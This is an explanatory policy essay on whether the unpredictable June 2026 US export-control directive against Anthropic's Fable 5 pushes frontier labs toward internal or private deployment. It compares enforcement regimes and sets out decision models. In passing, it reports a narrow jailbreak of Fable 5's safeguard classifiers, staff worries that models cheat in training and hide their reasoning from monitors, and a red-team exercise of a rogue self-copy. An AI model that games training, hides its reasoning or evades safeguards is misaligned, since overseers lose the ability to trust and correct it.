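# Does unpredictable enforcement push frontier AI into internal and private deployment?

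## What is the claim, and what do internal and private deployment mean?

Some writers on AI policy argue that a government can discourage companies from releasing AI models to the public by punishing releases unpredictably. A company that cannot tell which release will bring a penalty, or how large it will be, may keep its best models for its own staff (internal deployment) or share them only with a few chosen partners (private deployment). Journalists, academics, independent testers and ordinary customers then see less of the most capable AI.

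The main companies concerned, known in the field as labs, are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), staff spend months testing and refining the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini before customers get them. Some internal use therefore comes before every release. The dispute is about models that stay inside the company for longer than testing requires, or permanently.

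The question became practical in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its public release, and Anthropic shut the model down for everyone. The government has not published the directive, and most of what outsiders know of its terms comes from Anthropic, which is a party to the dispute.

### Who gets to use a model

Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, with no outside customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". For instance, Google's engineers write code with Gemini for Google, an assistant the company does not offer to anyone else. The starting date is a matter of convention. Brinton's *If it's not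 safe for the public, it's not safe* points out that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, dated Anthropic's internal models from the day most employees could use them. By that measure, a model that only a small research team can use is not yet internally deployed.

Private deployment gives access only to selected outside organisations. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) recounts in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* that Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model it described as too good at finding and exploiting flaws in computer code for general release. The International AI Safety Report, which Stix and colleagues quote, classes access for private customers as external deployment, alongside public release. For the claim about enforcement, private deployment is closer to internal deployment, because most outsiders lack access in both cases. However, the selected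 organisations can examine the model and may find faults that its makers missed.

Public release opens a model to ordinary customers, with or without safeguards that block some requests. Fable 5, a constrained version of Mythos that anyone could pay to use, was a public release. The lab still runs a publicly released model on computers it controls and can switch it off. A lab that releases a model with open weights gives up that power, because it publishes the model's numerical parameters for anyone to download and run. The Chinese lab Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, while Fable 5 was unavailable. Immersive Labs' *Fable 5 is back*, a security company's blog post, notes that no order can take back copies already on people's laptops.

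In practice a lab can release a model and still keep much of it back. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from the middle of 2026, lists five ways in which insiders end up with better access than outsiders:

- The lab never releases the model, or gives it only to partners such as the military.
- The lab releases it, but months after staff began using it.
- The public version carries safeguards that do not bind staff.
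- The price or the usage limits put heavy use out of reach.
- Outsiders cannot retrain the model for their own tasks, as staff can.

The release gap is the difference between a lab's best internal model and its best public one. It can be measured by date or by capability, and the two measures can diverge. Suppose the best internal model speeds up research by a factor of U(T) at time T, and outsiders have the model from δ weeks earlier. The insiders' advantage is then U(T)/U(T−δ). This ratio stays constant if U grows exponentially, but rises if U grows faster than that, even if the delay stays the same. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with a forecasting model's projections. In June 2028, insiders would work 2.8 times as fast as people without AI, and outsiders three months behind would work perhaps twice as fast. By February 2029, the figures would be 84 times and 9 times.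 These projections are for software research, and the post's author expects them to overstate the gap for outsiders doing other kinds of work.

### Rules before release and penalties after it

An ex ante rule is a requirement that a company must meet before it releases or uses a model. Ex post enforcement is a penalty, order or lawsuit that follows a release or a harm. In *Leviathan Waking*, Dean W. Ball (2026), a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, illustrates the difference by imagining a United States with a large pharmaceutical industry and no Food and Drug Administration. A company develops a powerful drug, warns that it is dangerous at slightly too high a dose, and sells it without going through a review that the government has called voluntary. A few patients are hospitalized. The government then bans the drug indefinitely, even though there was no rule for the company to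 break. Nobody can tell whether the government wants a remedy for this side effect, a remedy for all side effects or an apology.

This is Ball's own reading of the Fable 5 dispute, and it broadly matches that month's policy. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes an executive order, signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026, under which developers could choose to give the government up to thirty days' access to a model before release. The directive against Fable 5 came ten days later, after the model had been released.

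Enforcement is unpredictable when a careful firm could not have foreseen its trigger, target, timing or size from published standards. Enforcement before or after the conduct can be either predictable or unpredictable. Drivers can foresee a speeding fine, which is ex post, while a licensing office with no published criteria can be erratic even though its decisions are ex ante. Severity is also a separate matter, since a ruinous penalty for breaking a clear rule is predictable. The newsletter Transformer combined unpredictability with timing when it called the action against Fable 5 "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The claim about secrecy depends on enforcement being arbitrary, rather than on its being post-hoc.

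### Four links in the argument

The claim is a chain, and it holds only if each of these statements is true:

1. Enforcement after release is unpredictable.
2. It falls more heavily on released models than on unreleased ones.
3. Labs respond by withholding models, and not by taking more care or by releasing anyway.
4. Withholding reduces outside scrutiny, meaning examination of a model by people the lab neither employs nor controls.

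Complaints that enforcement is unpredictable are easy to find. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) writes that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. His concern is free expression, and he could be right about that even if no lab has kept a model from public release.

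It is less clear that secrecy protects a lab. Anthropic says the June directive covered its own foreign employees, and Ball relays reports that the company also had to suspend internal use. Transformer reported in *Government control of AI has begun* that the White House had also intervened over Mythos, with no specific authority to block a deployment. If officials can restrict a model that only staff or partners use, a lab gains less by withholding it from the public. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, wants legal safeguards to cover risky non-public uses as well as public releases.

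The step from fearing enforcement to withholding a model needs the most evidence, because a frightened company has other choices. It can strengthen its safeguards, show the model to officials first, or accept the risk for the sake of the revenue. Economists and lawyers call it avoidance behaviour when someone gives up a risky activity altogether instead of doing it more carefully, and the claim requires avoidance. This is expensive for a lab, because every week of delay uses up part of the short period when a new model earns its best margins. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Ball explains that labs recoup a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink.

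Withholding a model from release does not end all scrutiny either. METR has studied models used only inside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Robert Wiblin describes one part of that work, in which a tester spent three weeks embedded at Anthropic, playing an evil Claude trying to launch a rogue copy of itself undetected. An embedded evaluator may learn things that no customer could. But there are very few such evaluators, and a public release lets anyone examine the model.

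### Who makes the claim

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, gave the fullest account of the incentive to withhold models in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), published on 2 December 2026. He argues that once AI does much of the work of building better AI, which the field calls recursive self-improvement, the drawbacks to a leading lab of releasing its best model grow and the benefits shrink.

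Releasing a model takes extra work that slows research. A lab has to build user interfaces and filters that catch dangerous requests, make secure arrangements with cloud companies, and involve lawyers and press officers. It also has to train the model in skills that are useless to the research loop, such as designing slides. Releasing a model also carries political risk. Patel thinks AI is a year or two from automating some white-collar jobs from end to end, while noting that this doesn't yet appear in the data. If each release then threatens another group of workers, labs may worry that releasing will "bring the hammer of the government or public reaction down on them", and that doing the same research in private will not.

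Patel expects a lab to earn more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling somewhat more of its present models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces the figures Patel relies on, which come from a leaked investor letter by Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and more than 70% of its computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. If these estimates are roughly right, customers already use less than half of Anthropic's computing power.

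Patel's argument supports a weaker claim than the one about unpredictable enforcement. He predicts labs' behavior from their incentives and cites no model that a lab kept back for fear of the government. The backlash he describes would come from lost jobs and public anger, which a lab could foresee. A lab certain of a crackdown would have the same motive to hide its models as a lab that was unsure, so his reasoning addresses whether release provokes more backlash than secrecy but leaves open whether unpredictable penalties lead labs to hide models. Most of the other disadvantages he describes would remain under a perfectly predictable government. His proposed rule, that a model must spend 90 days in public use before it may help build its successor, would apply whatever the lab's motive.

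Jordan Arel comes closer to addressing unpredictability in *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* (Arel, 2026), a post of 25 June 2026 that he labels "low-confidence shower thoughts" on a subject outside his technical depth. He suggests that the ban may chill American AI because the government has given no clear guidance on what companies may release "(or even use internally)". He predicts that American developers will slow down relative to Chinese ones. This differs from a shift to internal deployment, because a lab that slows down has fewer advanced models to use internally or release. His parenthesis also counts against such a shift, since a lab that is equally unsure what it may use internally is no safer keeping a model in-house.

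*Model access for third-parties* also predicts that the government will widen the gap by making releases harder on grounds of competitiveness and security. Its author gave a "maybe 10%" chance that Mythos-level models would be the last generation on general sale. One commenter doubted even that, asking how labs could keep their revenue growing without selling better models. The author replied that labs might rely on wider uptake of existing models, private demonstrations to investors, or state money.

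In this version, officials restrict the release themselves, and the lab's fear of a later penalty may play no part. Something similar happened that same month, when the government let Anthropic supply its latest models to a named list of around 100 American companies and agencies, as the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) reported. Anthropic deployed the models privately because it was obeying an order, so the case is poor evidence that labs limit deployment voluntarily.

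### The rival explanation

Labs would have reasons to hold models back even if no government penalised anyone, the most obvious being that a model may be too dangerous to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that some people in and around the labs are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The technical worries they described are that models cheat to earn higher scores in training and hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

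The danger a model poses is a better reason to keep it from the public than to use it in-house. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Patel similarly argues that a model too poorly controlled for customers is even more dangerous when it is building its successor. A lab might still withhold a model from the public because it is dangerous, whether or not that is consistent with using it in-house.

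Cost is another possible reason to restrict a model. *The Day After Mythos* reports that when Anthropic restricted Mythos, some observers suspected a marketing exercise or a cover for a shortage of computing power, though it is inclined to believe Anthropic's stated reasons.

Labs may also keep a model internal to deny rivals a useful tool. As AI Frontiers put it, "Why give competitors the same tools that could accelerate your own research?" Stix and colleagues argue more fully that AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable labour, so the lab that first automates their work pulls further ahead with each round and may taper off outside sales to protect its lead. Both pieces date from 2025, well before the action against Fable 5, and neither's prediction that models will stay internal depends on unpredictable enforcement.

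Labs would hold back models under any of these explanations, so counting unreleased models cannot show which one is right. Timing is more informative. The fear-of-enforcement explanation would gain support if labs that had been releasing freely began to hold back after a surprising penalty, while their costs and safety worries stayed much the same. Mythos does not fit that pattern, because Anthropic restricted it in April, two months before the directive.

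## How unpredictable has enforcement against released models been?

The June 2026 directive was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Whether a careful company could have foreseen it depends largely on what officials told Anthropic beforehand, and the two sides disagree about that. The directive is unpublished, but Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes a copy, so outsiders do not have to rely entirely on Anthropic's account of its terms.

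### From the executive order to the restored models

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to these models before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, and it gave companies no rights they could enforce in court.

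Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week into those 60 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's safeguards rely heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. As a safety margin, Anthropic set them to block many harmless cybersecurity questions too. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave access only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

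According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch to try to break Fable's safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. Anthropic says it warned at launch that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks.

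Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found one within days. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

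Accounts of the next day conflict. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), administration officials describe three calls in which they urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model voluntarily. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but did not promise to withdraw the model. A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". A person close to Anthropic told Politico that nobody begged or even asked, and that the White House set a 90-minute deadline without giving details of the threat.

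Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon. Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it had switched both models off for everyone by 10 p.m.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, about particular customers in China. Lawfare notes that the letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. The department had never applied one so broadly before.

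On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, counts 18 days offline. The directive had applied to both the public model and the privately deployed one. The private one came back a few days sooner, which is the only protection private deployment may have given Anthropic.

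### Which danger did officials have in mind?

Reuters reported that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic says he gave no specifics and that officials described the jailbreak to the company only verbally. An essay in the Harvard Law Review finds that the restriction did not match the reason given for it. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns users from a defined set of countries, but his restriction applied to all foreign nationals, and he did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

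Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, gave the fullest on-the-record statement while answering questions from House members. He said "it wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, did the assessment work.

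Other officials stressed Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote publicly that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it (Albergotti 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an unnamed senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness". People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. Albergotti also cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

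A week after the directive, while the controls were still in force, Trump said he did not see Anthropic as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

These reasons are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service could use a jailbreak to reach abilities that Anthropic had meant to block, but they call for different precautions. A rival lab trying to avoid the same treatment would not know from the public statements whether to strengthen its classifiers, vet its partners more strictly or answer officials more deferentially, because the statements supported all three.

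Anthropic's main defence is that the jailbreak gave users nothing new. It tried the reported tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed none of the abilities that the Amazon researchers had shown.

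Anthropic is an interested party, but it had some outside support. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to the government that the company's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". FOX Business reports a more alarming version, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. In that case, tests on weaker models would be irrelevant, because those models have no such abilities to unlock. Amazon has declined to discuss what it told the government, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

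### Scoring the directive on five tests

Companies can predict enforcement more easily if the authority has published a standard, gives notice before it acts, treats rivals alike, states its reason and allows appeals. The directive fell short on most of these criteria.

Anthropic had no published standard for how well a model had to resist jailbreaks, and the agencies had not yet produced the classified tests or the voluntary framework. If officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, no lab could have complied. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement from a group of security researchers, argues that the government could not apply such a standard consistently, because jailbreaking is a weakness of language models in general.

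Existing export guidance even suggested that the directive was outside the department's powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department took the view that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Companies had long relied on these opinions. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which implies that its sponsors thought the department had none.

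Even in the officials' version, Anthropic got only a few hours' notice on the day, in telephone calls. The administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), but that threat concerned a foreign organisation's access to Mythos. Anthropic could tell from it that officials were willing to use export controls, but not that a jailbreak of Fable 5 would prompt them.

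The evidence that the government treated developers unequally is strong but incomplete. The government restricted Anthropic's models while models that could apparently do the same tasks stayed on sale. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, so Anthropic was not the only lab under pressure. But OpenAI got a request before release, while Anthropic got an order after it. "Is informed" letters are private, so other developers may have received undisclosed ones.

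Officials gave several reasons for the directive rather than one, so it partly meets the test of giving a reason. It also partly meets the test of allowing an appeal. Anthropic could apply for a licence or go to court, but it had no published criteria for success. Two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress asked Lutnick in a letter dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), what would lead him to restore access, how long it would take and who would decide. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's legal authority.

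Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Still, Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the partial approval did little to settle whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export. A lab planning its next release therefore learned little about what the law allows.

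### Three other kinds of enforcement

The table applies the same tests to the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, an investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the European Union's AI Act.

| | Published standard | Prior notice | Equal treatment | Stated reason | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce directive, June 2026 | None | Hours, on the officials' account | Doubtful | Several, with little detail | Licence or courts, without published criteria |
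| Pentagon designation, early 2026 | A legal label new to US companies | A long public dispute | Anthropic alone | Refusal of contract terms | Courts |
| FTC probe, 2026 | A broad ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Demands for evidence before any penalty | Several labs | Possible consumer protection violations | The commission, then courts |
| EU AI Act, fines since August 2026 | Written duties | Preliminary findings and a hearing before a fine | Same duties above a threshold | Reasoned decision | EU courts |

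The Pentagon dispute began over a contract in which the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and the control of autonomous weapons. When they failed to agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Herrera and Nolan report that the government had never given that label to an American business. The label bars the military from using Anthropic's models and bars contractors from using them in their work for the Pentagon.

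Anthropic could see that refusing would anger its customer, but it had no precedent for predicting the penalty. It sued, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting it. The foundation's *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) calls the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best".

The choice of penalty in this case was probably the most erratic of the four, but the case gives little support to the claim about secrecy. The Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for refusing to supply models on its terms, and the same dispute would have arisen even if Anthropic had never sold a model to the public. Some observers suspect that the dispute also made officials more willing to act in June, but Sacks denies any connection.

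The FTC's investigation is more conventional. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the commission was looking into possible consumer protection violations. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios) reported that the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The procedure is fairly predictable, since the commission has long had power over unfair and deceptive practices and a company can contest its demands. The outcome is harder to predict because "unfair" is a broad word, and nobody has established which failures of a model's safeguards it covers. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models.

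The AI Act sets out the duties of European companies and their American rivals. Developers must presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a systemic risk, and must assess and reduce that risk. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine once it is imposed.

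The Commission can also require a company to restrict or recall a model, so European enforcement can be as drastic as American enforcement. But companies can learn more in advance about the trigger, the procedure and the maximum fine in the EU. This comparison slightly favors the EU, because it sets a written European procedure against American enforcement in an actual crisis. Terms such as "systemic risk" leave the Commission a lot of discretion, and how evenly it uses that discretion can be judged only from its decisions in contested cases.

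### Was the directive less erratic than it looked?

Officials had given Anthropic more warning than the three days between release and directive suggest. The company itself had raised the alarm when it restricted Mythos in April, and *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) traces the executive order partly to that announcement. After two months of public discussion about Mythos and cyberattacks, the government's strong reaction to a reported hole in Fable's safeguards was hardly a surprise.

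Relations had also worsened in private. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations that would receive Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Even so, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Sources told FOX Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that the Fable 5 release would be the first test case for the June order.

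A company that knew all this should have expected close scrutiny. Trump's order also left agencies' existing legal powers intact, so a cautious lawyer might have warned the company that a voluntary framework would not protect it from compulsory measures. But the government had taken part in testing the safeguards. Anthropic says that officials explicitly approved the release, while a person close to the company told Politico only that officials did not object. Either response would have made a ban three days later harder to foresee.

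The way the ban ended is also some evidence that enforcement was predictable. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests, and Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks of imposing them. A Commerce Department spokesman told Semafor that the department had acted quickly while protecting security. If officials wanted one fault fixed and lifted the controls once Anthropic had fixed it, other labs could draw a fairly clear lesson about how to get such controls lifted.

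The government probably required more of Anthropic than the repair. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements and the list of approved users. Four days later, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, dedicated staff and significant computing power for testing.

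Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the new classifier alone can hardly explain why Fable 5 was too dangerous on 12 June and acceptable on 30 June. In mid-June, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might come down to "an attitude fix".

On balance, the directive was unpredictable in its trigger, timing and scope. Anthropic could have guessed that it was a likely target and that export controls were among the government's tools. But it could not have predicted from any published standard that one reported jailbreak would lead to a worldwide licence requirement within three days. Anthropic's position as a likely target matters for the wider claim because, if other labs attributed the ban to its bad relations with the administration, they had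 less reason to fear one themselves, at least until the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

### Attempts to write the rules down

Anthropic's own proposal addresses the disagreement over how serious the Amazon finding was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, with four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow.
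- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique unlocks.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

Under Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on breadth and, because weaker models matched it, on capability gain. Under FOX Business's account, it would score high on both. With a shared scale, the two sides would at least have known which facts to check. Anthropic still would not have known what score would lead the government to intervene, because the draft deals mainly with how companies should respond. A voluntary industry scale also does not bind the Commerce Department, and a company that helps write it has an interest in where the thresholds are set.

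The government's counterpart is the voluntary testing framework that Trump ordered in June. White House staff reviewed the finished document with companies on 4 August, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Sources described some of its contents in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers models that have closed weights, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release.

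Even the companies at the meeting knew the rules imperfectly. They had commented on a draft, but they were working largely from memory because the White House did not let them scan or photograph the final version, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The June order lets developers ask the government whether a particular model is covered, but this helps a large lab with regular contacts in Washington more than a small one. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' fears that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview and that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the framework published.

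The administration could have made its threshold public. Mayer Brown suggested that once the Commerce Department had identified the technical features that concerned it, it could publish them in an existing holding category of the export control list. Classifying some of the tests is reasonable, because full disclosure might help attackers or let labs train their models to pass. That risk is a weaker reason to withhold the procedure, the deadlines or the way to contest a decision.

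CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework. It may have done so since, though no news outlet appears to have reported its publication.

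## Why might uncertainty about penalties change a decision to release?

A lab that has finished a model can sell it or keep it for its own staff. Let R be the value of releasing the model, including the use that staff go on making of it, and let I be the value of purely internal use. Each choice also has an expected penalty: the size of each possible penalty multiplied by its probability, all added up. A lab that cares only about averages releases the model if

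R − (expected penalty for release) > I − (expected penalty for internal use).

The lab releases the model if the extra value of release over internal use, R − I, exceeds the extra expected penalty. If release is worth 100 and internal use 60, the lab will accept up to 40 more in expected penalties to release. An expected penalty of 30 on release has little effect if internal use carries an expected penalty of 25, because the difference is only 5.

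Anthropic has warned investors about some penalties that depend mainly on releasing a model and others that don't. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's position on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Regulators could penalize the company for its opinions whether or not it released its next model, so this risk would barely affect the decision. The prospectus also warns that government actions could cost the company revenue, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026). A lab earns revenue only from models that customers can use, so this risk applies mainly if it releases the model.

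The value of internal use matters as much as the penalties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Suppose internal use becomes worth 85 instead of 60. A fixed charge of 20 would then lower the value of release from 100 to 80, and the company would keep the model internal. A lab could therefore become more secretive over time even if the government did not become less predictable.

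Unpredictability does not appear in the condition. A lab that cares only about expected cost treats a certain charge of 20 and a one-in-five chance of losing 100 alike. A surprising penalty may still discourage other labs from releasing, because they now think a penalty is more likely, but a published rule with the same expected cost would discourage them just as much. Unpredictability has its own effect only if the lab can learn something by waiting, dislikes risk, cannot pay the full penalty, or can reduce its chance of a penalty by taking more care.

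### One model under four kinds of penalty

In each case below, release is worth 100, internal use is worth 60 and carries no penalty, and waiting one period reduces the value of whatever the lab does next by a tenth. That reduction is net of the value staff get from using the model during the wait.

| Penalty for release | Release now | Wait one period | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A known charge of 20 | 100 − 20 = 80 | 0.9 × 80 = 72 | Release |
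| (b) A 20% chance of an irreversible loss of 100, and waiting reveals whether it will fall | 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 80 | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 54 = 82.8 | Wait |
| (c) The same odds, but waiting reveals nothing | 80 | 0.9 × 80 = 72 | Release |
| (d) A 10% chance of a penalty of 200, when the lab can lose at most 50 | 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 95 | 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 | Release |

Case (a) assumes the lab knows the charge and can pay it. The charge works like a tax on release, and it would have to exceed 40 for the lab to keep the model internal.

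The average loss in case (b) is still 20, but the lab can now act on what it learns. Four times in five, it learns that no penalty is coming and releases one period late, for a payoff of 90. Otherwise, it keeps the model internal, for a payoff of 54. This assumes that waiting fully reveals whether a penalty is coming, and that a penalised lab loses everything, including internal use of the model.

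In case (c) the lab learns nothing by waiting, perhaps because officials decide only after they see a release, so delay only costs it money. This is a problem for the claim that unpredictable enforcement encourages secrecy, because the more arbitrary the enforcement is, the less a lab can learn about it by waiting.

Case (d) assumes that the lab runs out of money before it has paid the penalty, and that nobody can recover what it earned from the release. The nominal penalty averages 20 but costs the lab only 5 on average. Release is therefore worth 15 more to the lab than under the known charge of 20, so the uncertainty encourages release.

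### The value of waiting

Case (b) applies an idea from the economics of investment. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983), Ben Bernanke argued that an investor who cannot undo a project must weigh the extra returns from starting early against the information gained by waiting. In a 1980 working paper of the same title, Bernanke gives the rule of thumb that an investor should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that committing is a mistake times the size of that mistake.

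In case (b), a penalised release leaves the lab with 0, when internal use would have given it 60. This mistake has a probability of 20%, so avoiding it is worth 12 in expectation. With full information and no delay, the lab could expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92. Waiting reduces that by a tenth, or 9.2, to 82.8, which is 2.8 more than the 80 the lab could expect from releasing immediately.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates the same point with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the firm should wait even though building now would be profitable. But if the factory cost less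 than $642, the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit, and the firm should build at once. By the same logic, a lab would release a model despite the uncertainty if the model were lucrative enough.

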